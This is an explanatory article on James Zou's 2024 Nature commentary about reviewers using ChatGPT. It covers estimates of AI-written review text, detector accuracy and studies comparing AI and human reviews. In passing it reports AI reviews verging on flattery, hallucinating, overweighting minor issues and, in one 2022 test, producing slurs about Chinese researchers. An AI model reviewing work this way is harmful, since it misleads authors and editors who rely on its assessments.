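# James Zou's Nature commentary on using ChatGPT responsibly in peer review

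## What did Zou argue in Nature, and what led him to it?

Peer review is the assessment of a research paper by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some reviewers have drafted or rewritten their assessments with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write and respond in ordinary language. On 7 November 2024, *Nature* published a one-page opinion piece about this practice by James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University. In *ChatGPT is transforming peer review* (2024), Zou called for guidelines on how reviewers use LLMs and argued against a ban.

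His evidence came from computer-science conferences, mostly in AI. His research group had already tested using an LLM to comment on papers, and had estimated how much of the text in conference reviews came from LLMs.

### How a conference reviews papers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which select papers on a fixed timetable. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the leading AI conferences. According to its guide for reviewers, authors submitted papers for the 2025 meeting by 1 October 2024, reviewers indicated which ones they would like to read, and from 14 October they had about three weeks to write their reviews. Each paper had four reviewers on average, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). A review contains a summary of the paper, its strengths and weaknesses,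 questions for the authors, and scores, including an overall rating from 1 to 10.

In mid-November the authors received their reviews and had two weeks to respond with a written rebuttal, which often leads to a discussion with the reviewers. Authors could revise the paper in that time, and reviewers could change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, could call a meeting about borderline cases and then recommended a decision. ICLR runs this process on the website OpenReview and makes the reviews public, including those of rejected papers, so anyone can study tens of thousands of them at once, as Zou's group did.

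Reviewers are usually unpaid and fit reviewing around their own research and teaching, as Quach (2024) pointed out in *Researchers warned against using AI to peer review academic papers*. They also have more papers to review. Submissions to ICLR rose twelvefold, from 960 for 2018 to 11,603 for 2025. In *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, Zou put the growth at 47% for 2024 and 61% for 2025, and said the load often made review quality inconsistent.

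LLM-written reviews may be poor, but human reviews often are too, and complaints about them are older than ChatGPT. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at another large AI conference, NeurIPS, in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions. They also cite a survey of 11,800 researchers in which 98% called peer review essential and 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they received.

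### The study of GPT-4's comments

Zou told Inside Higher Ed in October 2023 that the review system was "really stressed" and that good reviewers with time to spare were hard to find. That month his group released *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether an LLM could supply some of the missing feedback. The group wrote a program that fed a paper's text to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked for comments under four headings: significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions for improvement. GPT-4 read only about the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was enough for the average ICLR paper but for only about half of the average paper in the Nature family of journals. It could not read figures.

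The researchers compared GPT-4's criticisms with those that human reviewers had made of the same papers. For 3,096 papers in Nature-family journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's points matched a point made by a given human reviewer, compared with 28.58% between two human reviewers. For 1,709 ICLR papers, the figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. To test whether GPT-4's comments were generic, the researchers swapped them between papers from the same journal and field. The match fell to 0.43%, so the comments were specific to their papers.

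GPT-4 also did the matching, which is a weakness in the design. To address it, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had four people check the matching on 400 papers, as reported in the journal version, *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* The four found similar rates, 28% for GPT-4 against a human and 25% for two humans. A match still shows only that a human raised the same point, which may be wrong or trivial. GPT-4 was also about eleven times less likely than human reviewers to comment on a paper's novelty, and it mentioned the implications of the research about seven times as often.

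In the second half of the study, 308 researchers from 110 US institutions received GPT-4's comments on papers of their own. Of these, 57.4% found the comments helpful or very helpful. The study's other headline figure is that 82.4% found them more useful than the feedback of at least some human reviewers, and its make-up is less flattering than it sounds:

- 41.9% rated the comments below many human reviews but above some
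- 20.1% rated them about level with human feedback
- 20.4% rated them above it.

The participants had also volunteered, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged that people who sign up for such a study probably like AI more than most people do. Some participants complained that GPT-4's comments were vague and of little help on the design of a method.

These results are for a 2023 model that later ones have long since surpassed. Based on them, the group recommended LLM feedback mainly to authors before they submit a paper. It said reviewers should read the manuscript closely and assess it independently, and that generating a review without a thorough reading would undermine the review process.

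By then some reviewers were already using LLMs. In March 2024, Liang, Izzo and colleagues, again including Zou, estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* how much of the text in reviews at four AI conferences was AI-modified, meaning that an LLM had written or substantially rewritten it, beyond correcting spelling and grammar. They declined to call the practice good or bad, and hoped their data would help others write guidelines. But they raised a concern about homogenisation, in which reviews become less varied and authors hear similar points from reviewers who should be independent. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) has since found that reviews of the same ICLR paper increasingly repeat each other.

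### The argument of the commentary

Eight months later, Zou turned from measuring AI use in peer review to advising on it. *James Zou* (2024), a notice from his department, Stanford's Department of Biomedical Data Science, quotes the commentary's subtitle: AI writes "up to 17%" of reviews at major computer-science venues, and "We need guidelines before things get out of hand."

According to The Publication Plan's *ChatGPT and peer review*, the fullest published summary of the piece, Zou drew on an analysis of 50,000 reviews and reported that AI-generated text was more common in those submitted at the last minute. This suggests that lack of time is one reason reviewers use AI. Reviews containing AI-generated text tend to be formal and wordy, and often don't mention anything specific in the paper.

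He then described the faults of LLMs. Academica's *A call for guidelines on using ChatGPT in peer review responsibly*, a shorter summary, mentions a lack of depth and a tendency to overlook errors. The Publication Plan adds that LLMs struggle with deep scientific reasoning, can miss critical flaws in a paper's methods, and sometimes produce misguided assessments or "hallucinations", which are statements with no basis in fact. Participants in the GPT-4 study had made a similar complaint about methods a year earlier.

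Zou still saw suitable work for LLMs in peer review. Academica gives two examples: finding related papers, and turning a reviewer's vague suggestion into an edit that the authors can act on. When an LLM clarifies a suggestion, it helps to express a judgement the reviewer has already formed. Finding papers is riskier because an LLM can invent a reference. Zou considered LLMs unreliable even for retrieving and summarising information, and wanted human reviewers to verify everything LLMs produce.

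His view of the division of labour has changed little since. In a 2026 Stanford University interview, *Exploring AI’s growing role in scientific peer review*, he said AI is strongest at finding faults that anyone can check, such as a number in a table that disagrees with the text, and weaker at judging novelty and significance, where its opinions can verge on flattery. He added that this division might change as AI improves.

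According to The Publication Plan, Zou argued against a ban on the grounds that the adoption of AI in academic publishing is inevitable, so the scientific community should set rules for responsible use. This argument is about what a ban can achieve, and it leaves open whether peer review would be better off without LLMs. It would be much weaker if conferences could reliably catch reviewers who broke the ban.

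Zou therefore proposed that journals and conferences require reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs, and that they limit the software to a supporting role and leave decisions to people. He also wanted more human interaction during review. According to The Publication Plan, he saw OpenReview, where authors and reviewers discuss papers, as a promising model. Reviewers who have to answer the authors' questions have a reason to know the paper. Zou also called for more research into good practice, and concluded that community norms would let LLMs be of benefit "without compromising the integrity of the scientific process".

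### Other positions in 2023 and 2024

Much of this was already in print. Hosseini and Horbach (2023), in *Fighting reviewer fatigue or amplifying bias?*, published in May 2023, recommended that reviewers disclose any use of LLMs and accept full responsibility for the accuracy, tone, reasoning and originality of their reports. They spelled out what a disclosure should contain:

- the prompts
- the ideas or sections of the review that the LLM affected
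- the date and time of use
- the parts of the manuscript that the reviewer fed into it.

They asked editors for the same openness and wanted training for reviewers. They thought LLMs were suitable, for now, for improving the first draft of a review but not for writing one from scratch. This is close to the supporting role Zou proposed for LLMs.

Hosseini and Horbach gave more weight to confidentiality and bias. An unpublished manuscript belongs to its authors, and a company may store whatever a reviewer pastes into its chatbot. In a small test for bias in December 2022, they asked ChatGPT for a cynical review of an early paper on COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, and it responded with slurs on the credibility of Chinese researchers. Three weeks later, the same request produced a polite refusal and a list of the study's limitations. They concluded that people must keep checking what such systems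 produce.

Hosseini and Horbach also saw a weakness in their main proposal. Reviewers can alter generated text, so nobody can establish whether a disclosure is true without some technical means of authentication. They had little hope for policing by software either, and warned in *Tools like ChatGPT can help, but transparency is vital* that using AI to detect misuse would start an arms race. Zou's call for disclosure faces the same difficulty. His 2024 commentary added an estimate of how common AI use in peer review had become.

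Several institutions had already adopted the ban that Zou rejected. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited its reviewers from using tools like ChatGPT to analyse applications or write critiques, as Inside Higher Ed reported in 2023. The publishers Taylor & Francis and Sage told Quach in May 2024 that they did not allow reviewers to use AI, citing confidentiality and transparency. ICLR's more permissive rules for its 2025 conference allowed LLMs as a "general-purpose assist tool" and held reviewers fully responsible for whatever appeared under their names. The reviewer guide did not require them to disclose anything, so Zou's proposal would have given them a new duty.

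Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed a much harsher response in an essay for Inside Higher Ed, apparently from the spring of 2024. She wanted AI conferences and journals to bar anyone caught using a chatbot for a review from publishing or reviewing with them for at least several years. She described spending an hour on a reply to a review that asked for "mathematical theory" and "user studies" without explaining what either should show. A student then ran the review through a detector, software that classifies an individual text as written by a person, by AI or by both. It attributed the two free-text sections to a chatbot. Rudin objected to the wasted time and the possible leak of her laboratory's unpublished work.

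Rudin's story supports Zou's premise more than it supports her own remedy. The conference already prohibited chatbot reviews, and she received one anyway. Heavier penalties might deter more reviewers, but a conference would first have to prove who had broken the rule, and Rudin's evidence was a detector's output. The two agreed on more than their remedies suggest. Rudin wrote that reviews at the top AI conferences had always been bad, which was why she had not noticed she was answering a machine.

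Zou was also trying out one of the uses he recommended. He was associate program chair of ICLR 2025, and on 9 October 2024 he and his colleagues announced an LLM system that would privately suggest to some reviewers how to make vague comments more specific. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and people would still make every decision. The system ran from 15 October to 12 November as a randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance so that differences between groups can be attributed to it. The system was still sending suggestions when the commentary appeared.

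## What does the figure of 17% measure?

The 17% figure is an estimate of the share of AI-modified sentences in the reviews for EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on language technology. It comes from the March 2024 paper by Liang and colleagues, who found lower shares at the three other conferences they studied. They did not estimate how many whole reviews an LLM had written.

The method estimates the share of AI-modified text across a whole collection of reviews, without identifying which reviews contain it. The symbol for this share is alpha (α).

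### How the method works

LLMs use certain words far more often than human reviewers do. In reviews for ICLR 2024, the first ICLR whose reviewers had access to ChatGPT, the word "meticulous" appeared about 35 times as often as before, "intricate" 11 times and "commendable" 10 times. Liang and colleagues turned such differences into an estimate in five steps:

1. They collected 40,132 reviews from ICLR 2018 to ICLR 2022, all from before ChatGPT's release.
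2. They gave an LLM the papers, along with the instructions that human reviewers had received, and had it write reviews of its own.
3. For each adjective, they calculated the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contained it. They left out the technical keywords that authors had listed for their papers.
4. From these shares they calculated how probable any given sentence would be if a human had written it (P) and if an LLM had (Q).
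5. They treated the newer reviews as a mixture of the two, (1 − α)P + αQ, and searched for the value of α that made the sentences in those reviews most likely. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

An invented example with a single word shows the arithmetic. Suppose the word occurs in 0.1% of human sentences, 2% of AI sentences and 0.3% of the sentences in a new set of reviews. The new rate must be a blend of the two old ones:

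0.3 = (1 − α) × 0.1 + α × 2

α = (0.3 − 0.1) / (2 − 0.1), or about 10.5%

The example also shows why the method can't be used to judge single sentences. Humans wrote nearly 90% of the new sentences, so even though they rarely use the word, they wrote about 30% of the sentences that contain it. Treating the word as proof of AI use would misclassify those sentences, even though the estimate for the whole collection is right.

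The real calculation uses all the adjectives at once. Liang and colleagues calculated the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities for every adjective it contains and every adjective it lacks, as if writers chose each one independently. Adverbs, verbs and nouns gave similar results, but adjectives gave the most stable ones.

### How they tested it

To check the method, the researchers mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, such as 5% or 20% AI, and compared the estimate with the true share. The human reviews were newer than those in step 1 but from before ChatGPT. The error stayed below 1.8 percentage points for ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. For CoRL 2022, a robotics conference, it stayed below 2.4 points, even though they had trained the method only on ICLR reviews. The best of three classifiers they tried for comparison was off by 6.2 points on ICLR reviews and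 11.2 points elsewhere.

Two further tests show what counts as AI-modified. When ChatGPT only corrected the typos and grammar of human reviews, α rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then condensed human reviews into outlines and had an LLM expand them into full reviews. The estimate closely matched the true share of expanded reviews. A high α can therefore come from reviewers who read the paper, noted their own criticisms and had ChatGPT write the prose.

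### What they found

| Venue | Reviews analysed | α before ChatGPT | α after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 27,992 | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 14,389 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL 2023 | 759 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 6,419 | no data | 16.9% |

The true share before ChatGPT should be close to zero, so the third column roughly shows the method's error at each conference. EMNLP has no such baseline, so the commentary's headline figure is the least well-checked of the four. It would still be the highest if its error were similar to those at the other conferences. Liang and colleagues found EMNLP's high share unsurprising, since language researchers would have been among the first to know LLMs well. But EMNLP supplied only 13% of the reviews, and the average for all four conferences, weighted by number of reviews, is about 11%.

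The researchers also built a separate version of the method for peer reviews from 15 Nature portfolio journals, and found no significant rise in AI-generated text after ChatGPT's release.

### From sentences to reviews to reviewers

Liang and colleagues wrote that they did not believe many reviewers were using ChatGPT to write entire reviews. But according to the commentary's summary line, as quoted by the Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science, up to 17% of reviews were "written by artificial intelligence". The unit changed again in 2025, when Thakkar, Zou and colleagues cited the ICLR estimate as 10.6% "of reviewers" using LLMs to help draft their reviews.

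These versions have different implications. If 10.6% is a share of sentences, it could mean that an LLM wrote one review in ten from start to finish. It could equally mean that an LLM wrote about two sentences in every 20-sentence review, so every paper still received some human judgement.

If the figure were a share of whole reviews, many authors would have cause for complaint. With four reviews per paper and AI-written reviews distributed at random, about 36% of ICLR papers would have at least one.

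The share of reviewers who used an LLM when drafting is probably higher than 10.6%, which is a share of sentences. If those reviewers let the LLM write only half their sentences, about 21% of reviewers would have had to use one to produce the same α. Latona and colleagues, whom *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites, found that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. Their method was different, but the share of reviews should be higher than the share of sentences if many reviews mix human and AI text.

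So the commentary's summary line probably overstates how many reviews came entirely from AI, and the 2025 wording probably understates how many reviewers used AI.

### What could distort the estimate

The method assumes that people still write as they did before ChatGPT. If reviewers pick up words that LLMs use often from their reading, the method counts some of their own sentences as AI-modified. If the human rate in the invented example had risen from 0.1% to 0.15%, the true α would be 8.1%, but the method would still give 10.5%.

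With newer models, the estimate can instead be too low. If a later LLM used the word in only 1% of its sentences, the true α would be about 22%, more than twice the estimate. Liang and colleagues advised others to use reference texts from the LLM that reviewers are most likely to use. Their own results held up when they trained the method on text from GPT-3.5, an older model, and tested it on GPT-4. But they measured the vocabulary of 2023, so anyone repeating the study on current reviews would need new AI text.

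Reviews by non-native English speakers could also cause errors in the estimate. The validation sets included many such reviews, and the estimates for those sets were accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a large change in who writes reviews could still affect the results.

### Why detectors are riskier for judging individuals

Researchers can measure the error of a corpus-level estimate on old reviews and allow for it, but when a detector wrongly flags a single review, its reviewer faces a false accusation. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews to see how often this would happen. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, then had LLMs polish those reviews, expand key points taken from them, or review the same papers from scratch.

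The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, did best. On the harder part of the test, with newer LLMs and more varied prompts, they labelled these shares of reviews as "AI":

| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0% | 1.0% |
| Written by a human, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by an LLM from a human's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by an LLM from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

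Detectors have improved since 2023, and Pangram rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI. But many conferences let reviewers polish their writing with an LLM, and detectors can mislabel these reviews as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues calculated that an error rate of 3% could produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025, which had over 75,000 reviews. That is a worst case, since it assumes that a human wrote every review and an LLM then polished it. The error rate also depends on the LLM. Pangram mislabelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

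If a conference bans LLMs altogether, failing to detect AI use is the more important error. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", so most reviewers who broke a ban in this way would escape notice. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of the same reviews "Human", so even the two best detectors can disagree widely. Reviewers can also disguise AI text with paraphrasing software. On an easier set of reviews, Pangram labelled all the wholly AI-written ones "AI" before paraphrasing but only 44.6% afterwards, although it labelled most of the rest "Mixed".

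Another approach is to examine a review's content as well as its style. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compares the points in a review with those in several AI-written reviews of the same paper, because different LLMs tend to raise similar points. The detector mislabelled fewer than 3.5% of LLM-polished human reviews as AI-written. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues present this as a strength, while Saha and colleagues consider a rate of about 3% unacceptable for enforcing a rule.

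The ICLR 2026 program chairs called the accuracy of detectors "far from perfect" and alerted area chairs only to reviews that two detectors had both flagged as entirely LLM-generated.

### Where use stands now

The clearest evidence of growth comes from studies that apply one detector to several years of reviews. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on 2021 reviews and ran it on samples of later ones. The share of ICLR reviews it classed as AI-generated rose from zero in 2023 to 7.3% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025.

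At *Nature Communications*, one of the journals where Liang and colleagues had found no significant change, the share rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025. Shen and Wang suggest that the earlier study ended too soon. The sharpest rise came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, around the time Zou's commentary appeared. Shen and Wang's samples were small, with 406 reviews from the journal for 2025, and all their AI training text came from a single LLM, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

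Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran his company's detector on nearly every ICLR 2026 review. It labelled 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. It labelled none of the human reviews from ICLR in 2022 as fully AI-generated, but that check is weak evidence of how it labels reviews with mixed authorship. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes many of these, since Pangram labelled over 90% of the reviews expanded from human points as "AI".

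*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) offers some support for Pangram's labels. It reports 58 cases, found by searching the comments on ICLR 2026 papers, in which someone accused a reviewer of using AI to write a review. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. However, the company had published its results online, so some accusers may have seen them before making their accusations.

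Use varies a lot between journals. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* found AI-generated text in 4.8% of reviewers' comments at ten cancer journals in 2024. The detector they used had wrongly flagged only 0.03% of comments from before ChatGPT. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues' *More Versus Better* (2026) ran Pangram on 10,389 reviews for the management journal *Organization Science* and also found an increase in AI use. They published only overall trends because they considered no detector fully reliable on a single text. A companion essay in the journal, *More Versus Better, Part III*, reports that over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement.

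The highest figures for LLM use come from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which banned LLMs for some reviewers and allowed others limited use. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on a sample of 800 reviews, weighted to represent the whole conference. For papers under the ban, it classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. For papers open to limited use, the share was 37.0%, although some of their reviewers were also under the ban. In a separate sample of reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to a policy, the share was 48.2% under the ban and 35.4% under limited use.

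Reviewers' own reports of LLM use differ from the detector's results. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, well below the share of reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written. Some reviewers may not have admitted their use, and the organisers had excluded anyone already caught. The ban also exempted the inadvertent use of LLMs in spelling and grammar checkers, so some of the reviews not classed as human-written may have been within the rules. Among reviewers allowed limited use, 91.5% reported using an LLM. Many had used one to understand the paper, which a detector cannot identify from the review.

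These shares of reviews are not directly comparable with α, which is a share of sentences, so the figures of 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 47.8% for ICML 2026 cannot be read as a rise in AI use from one to the other. If every review had 20 sentences and half of the reviews contained two sentences by an LLM, a detector that caught every case would class 50% of the reviews as something other than human-written, while α would be 5%. α also barely registers proofreading, whereas Pangram's "Mixed" label can include reviews that an LLM has only polished.

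## Are AI-written reviews superficial and alike?

Zou's commentary described AI-written reviews as wordy and short on specifics, and his group had worried that LLMs would make reviewers repeat each other. In 2024, the evidence for both concerns was correlational. Researchers have since compared AI and human reviews directly and found stronger evidence of repetition than of shallowness.

### The correlations of 2024

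Liang and colleagues also sorted the reviews into groups and estimated α, the share of AI-modified sentences, for each group. They found a higher α in:

- reviews submitted within three days of the deadline
- reviews without scholarly citations
- reviews whose writers reported low confidence in their own assessment
- reviews by people who did not reply to the authors' rebuttals.

To test for homogenisation, they converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and meaning had vectors close together. For each paper, they averaged the vectors of all its reviews and picked out the reviews nearest to and farthest from that average. They then estimated α separately for the nearest and farthest reviews across many papers. It was higher for the nearest reviews, which most resembled the others.

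None of this shows that ChatGPT made the reviews worse. Reviewers who are short of time have more reason to use it, and they may submit late, skip the citations, feel unsure and ignore the rebuttal whether or not they do. Reviewers with little to say probably make the obvious points, and they may be the ones who turn to an LLM. Two reviews with different criticisms could also have similar vectors if the same LLM polished both. A fairer test would require reviews whose origin is known.

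### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), an LLM examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

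The organisers asked authors and committee members how far they agreed with statements about the reviews, on a scale from −2 to +2. Across 5,834 responses, AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria and worse on three. The table shows the AI reviews' five largest advantages and all three disadvantages, marked with a minus sign.

| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
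|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |
| Containing technical errors | −0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

Superficial reviews would not score well on thoroughness and finding technical errors. The complaint about minor issues suggests poor judgement of what matters, which is a different fault. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

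The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. They also favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because only the human reviewers scored their papers. The pooled differences between AI and human reviews may therefore partly reflect who answered.

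The results also don't apply to a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot. Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers and found that their system caught substantially more of them than an LLM given a simple prompt.

### Comparisons with expert reviewers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with experts working under much better conditions than most conference reviewers. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service run by the Harvard institute that King directs. The service pays outside experts to read a draft before the author submits it to a journal, and to write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high.

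Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received the anonymised paper and the same instructions as the human reviewers. In the other, it had a prompt designed for an AI reviewer and could search the web.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company. It compared each pair of reviews twice, once in each order, and King and Worthington counted a win only if it chose the same review both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). They report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area, such as methods, theory and use of sources. When GPT-5.5 could also read the full paper, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

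An LLM judge may prefer text written by LLMs. King and Worthington therefore had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and separately compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage both times. Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written one review in each pair, also chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Their judgements are more convincing than GPT-5.5's, but the sample is small, apparently the same ten pairs for each editor.

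The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of human reviews, and they cited no invented sources. Hallucination was one of the faults Zou listed in 2024, and on this point, at least, a 2026 model did better than well-paid experts.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers, or what would happen if many journals switched to AI reviewing. The comparison also leaves out a large part of what journals use reviewers for, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Turner concludes that an accountable person should still decide what to publish.

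The largest comparison with human judges is Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. They first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance and then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

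The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The design also favored them, because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper. Human reviews averaged 8.8, which left more room for weak ones. In a comparison of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*.

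The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. Three of them accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: knowing too little about a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, and treating minor issues as serious. The last was also the main complaint at AAAI-26.

Two studies at medical journals reached conflicting results, as King and Worthington note. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The AI reviews also paid less attention to interpretation and originality, according to *Just Ask the Model*. In a study by Zancanaro and colleagues (2026), two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews AI had written. They rated reviews by Claude,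 ChatGPT and Gemini higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. An editor can rate a review highly without noticing that an LLM would raise the same points the next time it is asked for a review.

### Do the reviews repeat each other?

Journals and conferences ask several people to review a paper because one reviewer may catch what another misses, and because individual errors of judgement partly cancel out. Both benefits shrink when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose n reviewers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two reviewers' scoring errors is ρ. Their average score is then only as accurate as that of this many independent reviewers:

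n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With eight reviewers and an invented correlation of 0.3, the result is 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, found a loss of this size with real LLMs. They had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A single LLM's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as human errors. Even combined, the LLMs' reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised.

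When the LLMs read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). The researchers also asked nine LLMs to decide on each paper, as an area chair would. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The researchers tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

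This study uses human judgement as the standard, although some of the weaknesses that the LLMs missed may not have been real. It also doesn't count valid points that the LLMs raised and the humans overlooked. Such points may be common, because Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that about a quarter of the issues in their AI reviews were ones no human had raised. They too found that AI reviewers repeated each other much more than humans did, with an overlap of 21.0% between two AI reviewers and 3.1% between two humans.

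AI reviews can also resemble each other across papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues used AI to review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Questions like this can fit almost any paper, which supports Zou's complaint that AI text often lacks specifics.

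These experiments all used reviews written entirely by LLMs. Gusev instead studied reviews that conferences and journals had received, which mix human and AI work in unknown proportions. He had an LLM list the separate problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. He then divided the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

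Average overlap between reviews at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, so reviewers still mostly raise different points. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average to those in the other two, down from 6.12.

Gusev also compared reviews of the same paper, so that an obvious flaw in one paper could not distort the result. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-generated or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs in 2026 and 2027. A shared writing style could explain only a small part of this difference. Overlap rose by 0.5 percentage points when an LLM polished old human reviews without changing their content, and by 0.9 when it rewrote them from outlines.

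Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have asked an LLM for criticisms and reworded them, which a detector would miss. Gusev does not claim that LLMs caused the increase, since reviewers who use them may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Other research suggests that AI reviewers need not be so alike. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested six reviewing systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors. The systems caught similar numbers of errors, but often different ones, with correlations between pairs of systems ranging from 0.2 to 0.54. Several systems could therefore work well together as error checkers, even if their scores for papers' overall merit are correlated. The system in *ScholarPeer* (2026), which divides reviewing among several AI agents, scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human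 committees and only 0.01 to 0.02 for some models trained specifically for reviewing.

### Scores and how easily they change

Early studies found LLMs too generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), by Latona and colleagues, reported that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. In the experiment with 60 ICLR 2026 papers, Baumann and colleagues found that GPT and Claude, working alone, gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. But Kim, Deng and colleagues found that allowing reviewers limited use of LLMs left scores almost unchanged at ICML 2026, where the rules on LLM use were assigned at random.

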